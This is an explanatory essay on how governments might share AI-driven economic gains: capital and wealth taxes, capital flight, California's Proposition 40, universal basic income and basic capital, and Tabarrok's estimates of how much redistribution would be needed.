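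The flat tax would not stop ownership from becoming concentrated. Trammell and Patel favour taxing capital mainly because they want power as well as income to be widely shared. A household that only wants to pay its bills could be content with the flat tax, as long as the people who own everything can never stop the payments.

A tax on capital can also leave a small owner better off. Suppose average wealth is $1 million per household, and the government taxes everyone's wealth at 2 percent a year and divides the revenue equally among households. Our household, with $300,000, pays $6,000 and receives $20,000. It gains $14,000 a year because most of the revenue comes from people who own more.

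### Capital that can leave

That gain shrinks if capital moves to another country. If half of it left, each household would receive $10,000, and ours would still be $4,000 ahead. Our household would lose only if more than 70 percent left. But the country might also lose the future growth from that capital.

Trammell and Patel explain why fast growth would make it easier for capital to leave a country that raises taxes. Most machines stay where they are, but their owners can choose where to put new ones. An investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries could respond to a tax increase in one by putting all returns into the other. At a return of 5 percent, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about eight years. This would take 20 months at 28 percent and seven months at 100 percent.

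Today a factory's location is limited by its need for workers with the right skills. Robot factories could operate in empty deserts, at sea or eventually in space. Large countries can currently put pressure on tax havens, as the United States did in 2010 when it threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments if they hid American customers. But if capital alone drove growth, a haven that attracted enough of it might become too powerful for them to pressure.

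Owners can't move land abroad to escape a tax, but a tax on the income from land and other natural resources can raise at most about 5 percent of total income while that is their share. If output were $100,000 per person, taking all of that income would fund $5,000 a year for each person. At the same share, output per person would have to grow eightfold before the payment reached $40,000.

California's Proposition 40 is a small test of the argument about leaving. The measure, on the state's November 2026 ballot, proposed a one-time 5 percent tax on billionaires' wealth, mainly to pay for health care. It applies to any billionaire who lived in the state at the start of 2026, so leaving later wouldn't avoid the tax. The California Budget & Policy Center expected opponents to challenge this rule in court. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the measure and tried to reach a deal with the union behind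 it to withdraw it, but Time (2026) reported that the talks failed.

The union estimated that the tax would raise $100 billion. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who support the tax, argued that even if every billionaire left, the proceeds would cover 25 years of other lost taxes, according to The Washington Times (2026). But the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* cites an estimate that the state would end up $25 billion worse off, because billionaires who left would stop paying income tax there.

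Our household would owe nothing under such a measure. For those who pay, the burden depends on how fast capital grows. A single 5 percent levy costs an owner 15 months of returns if capital earns 4 percent a year, but about two months if it earns 28 percent.

Governments also rely on taxes on employment, which provided just over 67 percent of US government revenue in 2024, according to Dorrell. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that this revenue may shrink just when more people need help. Replacing it with taxes on capital income could be expensive. In a study of Britain by researchers at the International Monetary Fund, which Dorrell also describes, a 15 percent tax on capital income cost households more than twice as much in lost income as it raised, though many poorer households still gained.

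### Giving people money or giving them capital

Governments could share the gains in several ways. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) orders the main proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that produces the income.

| Proposal | What people receive | What control they have |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from owners | None |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government | Their vote in elections |
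| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares the state owns | The state votes as a shareholder on their behalf |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote as shareholders and receive dividends directly |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Machines or buildings of their own | They can shut down or even destroy what they own |

The last proposal, meant to show how far the idea could go, would let people switch off part of the capital. People who live on a government payment can't strike as workers can, and the switches would give them back some of that power. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and that building such switches into vital equipment would be very risky.

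They also think people may not need so much control, because the arrangements that now support retired people could keep other payments going too. But a wealth fund has a practical advantage over taxes, because it still receives dividends from a company that moves abroad.

The proposals would help our household at different times. A basic income helps immediately. A gift of $100,000 in shares pays $4,000 a year at a 4 percent return and $28,000 a year in the automated economy, so it helps little during the slow years and much more later. Some versions of universal basic capital would also restrict the sale of shares to stop people from spending everything. That rule would protect them in a boom, but a household that ran out of money before the boom would be unable to use its shares to buy food.

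### How much redistribution would be enough

The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) that AI would require less redistribution than people fear, because workers can earn as much from a smaller share of a much larger economy. In his example, the economy without AI grows by 2 percent a year and workers receive 60 percent of output. If AI raises growth to 10 percent, the economy without AI would be 47 percent as large as the economy with it after ten years. Workers would then need 0.6 × 47, or about 28 percent of output, to earn as much as they would have without AI. If they receive 22.9 percent, a transfer of 5.3 percent of output makes up the difference.

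The first three rows below are Tabarrok's scenarios. The last two apply the same arithmetic to less fortunate cases.

| After ten years, unless stated | Growth per year | Labour share | Transfer needed, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does little | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% |
| AI creates many new tasks for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| AI replaces most work and growth soars | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% |
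| AI replaces most work and growth is moderate | 5% | 22.9% | 22% |
| Growth soars, but the labour share falls within three years | 10% | 22.9% | 25% in year three |

Tabarrok accepts that redistribution becomes very difficult if the labour share collapses and growth stays ordinary. The last row shows that the same problem can arise on the way to a boom. If jobs disappear before output grows, the government has to raise a quarter of output at the start, and the bill becomes manageable only years later.

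These figures also treat workers as a single group. Tabarrok's *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026) extends Korinek and colleagues' scenarios to ten years and finds that workers as a whole need help only in the modest scenario. But in the extreme scenario, making up the losses of office and professional workers in 2030 would take about 9 percent of output. Korinek and colleagues say that no government has ever compensated people on that scale for technological change.

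Tabarrok considers this too gloomy. Accountants who retire don't need to retrain as nurses, and young people can choose nursing from the start. Governments have also found large sums quickly before. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of output in 2020. Britain spent about 5 percent of output on compensation when it abolished slavery, but the money went to the slaveowners, so the example is not very reassuring for people without power.

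Tabarrok also suggests moving taxes from wages to consumption. When workers receive 45 percent of income and do about 45 percent of the spending, every dollar moved saves them 55 cents. That would help people who still have jobs, but our household has no wages to tax. Moving taxes worth 5 percent of output would require a consumption tax of roughly 7.5 percent, which would cost the household $3,000 a year. Tabarrok recognises that people without work would also need payments.

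The household wouldn't need savings if those payments came early and were large enough, but if they came late, its savings would have to last until then. The household is in most danger if a government is too slow to pay it and too weak to protect its property, because the household could then be left with neither payments nor savings in the same crisis.
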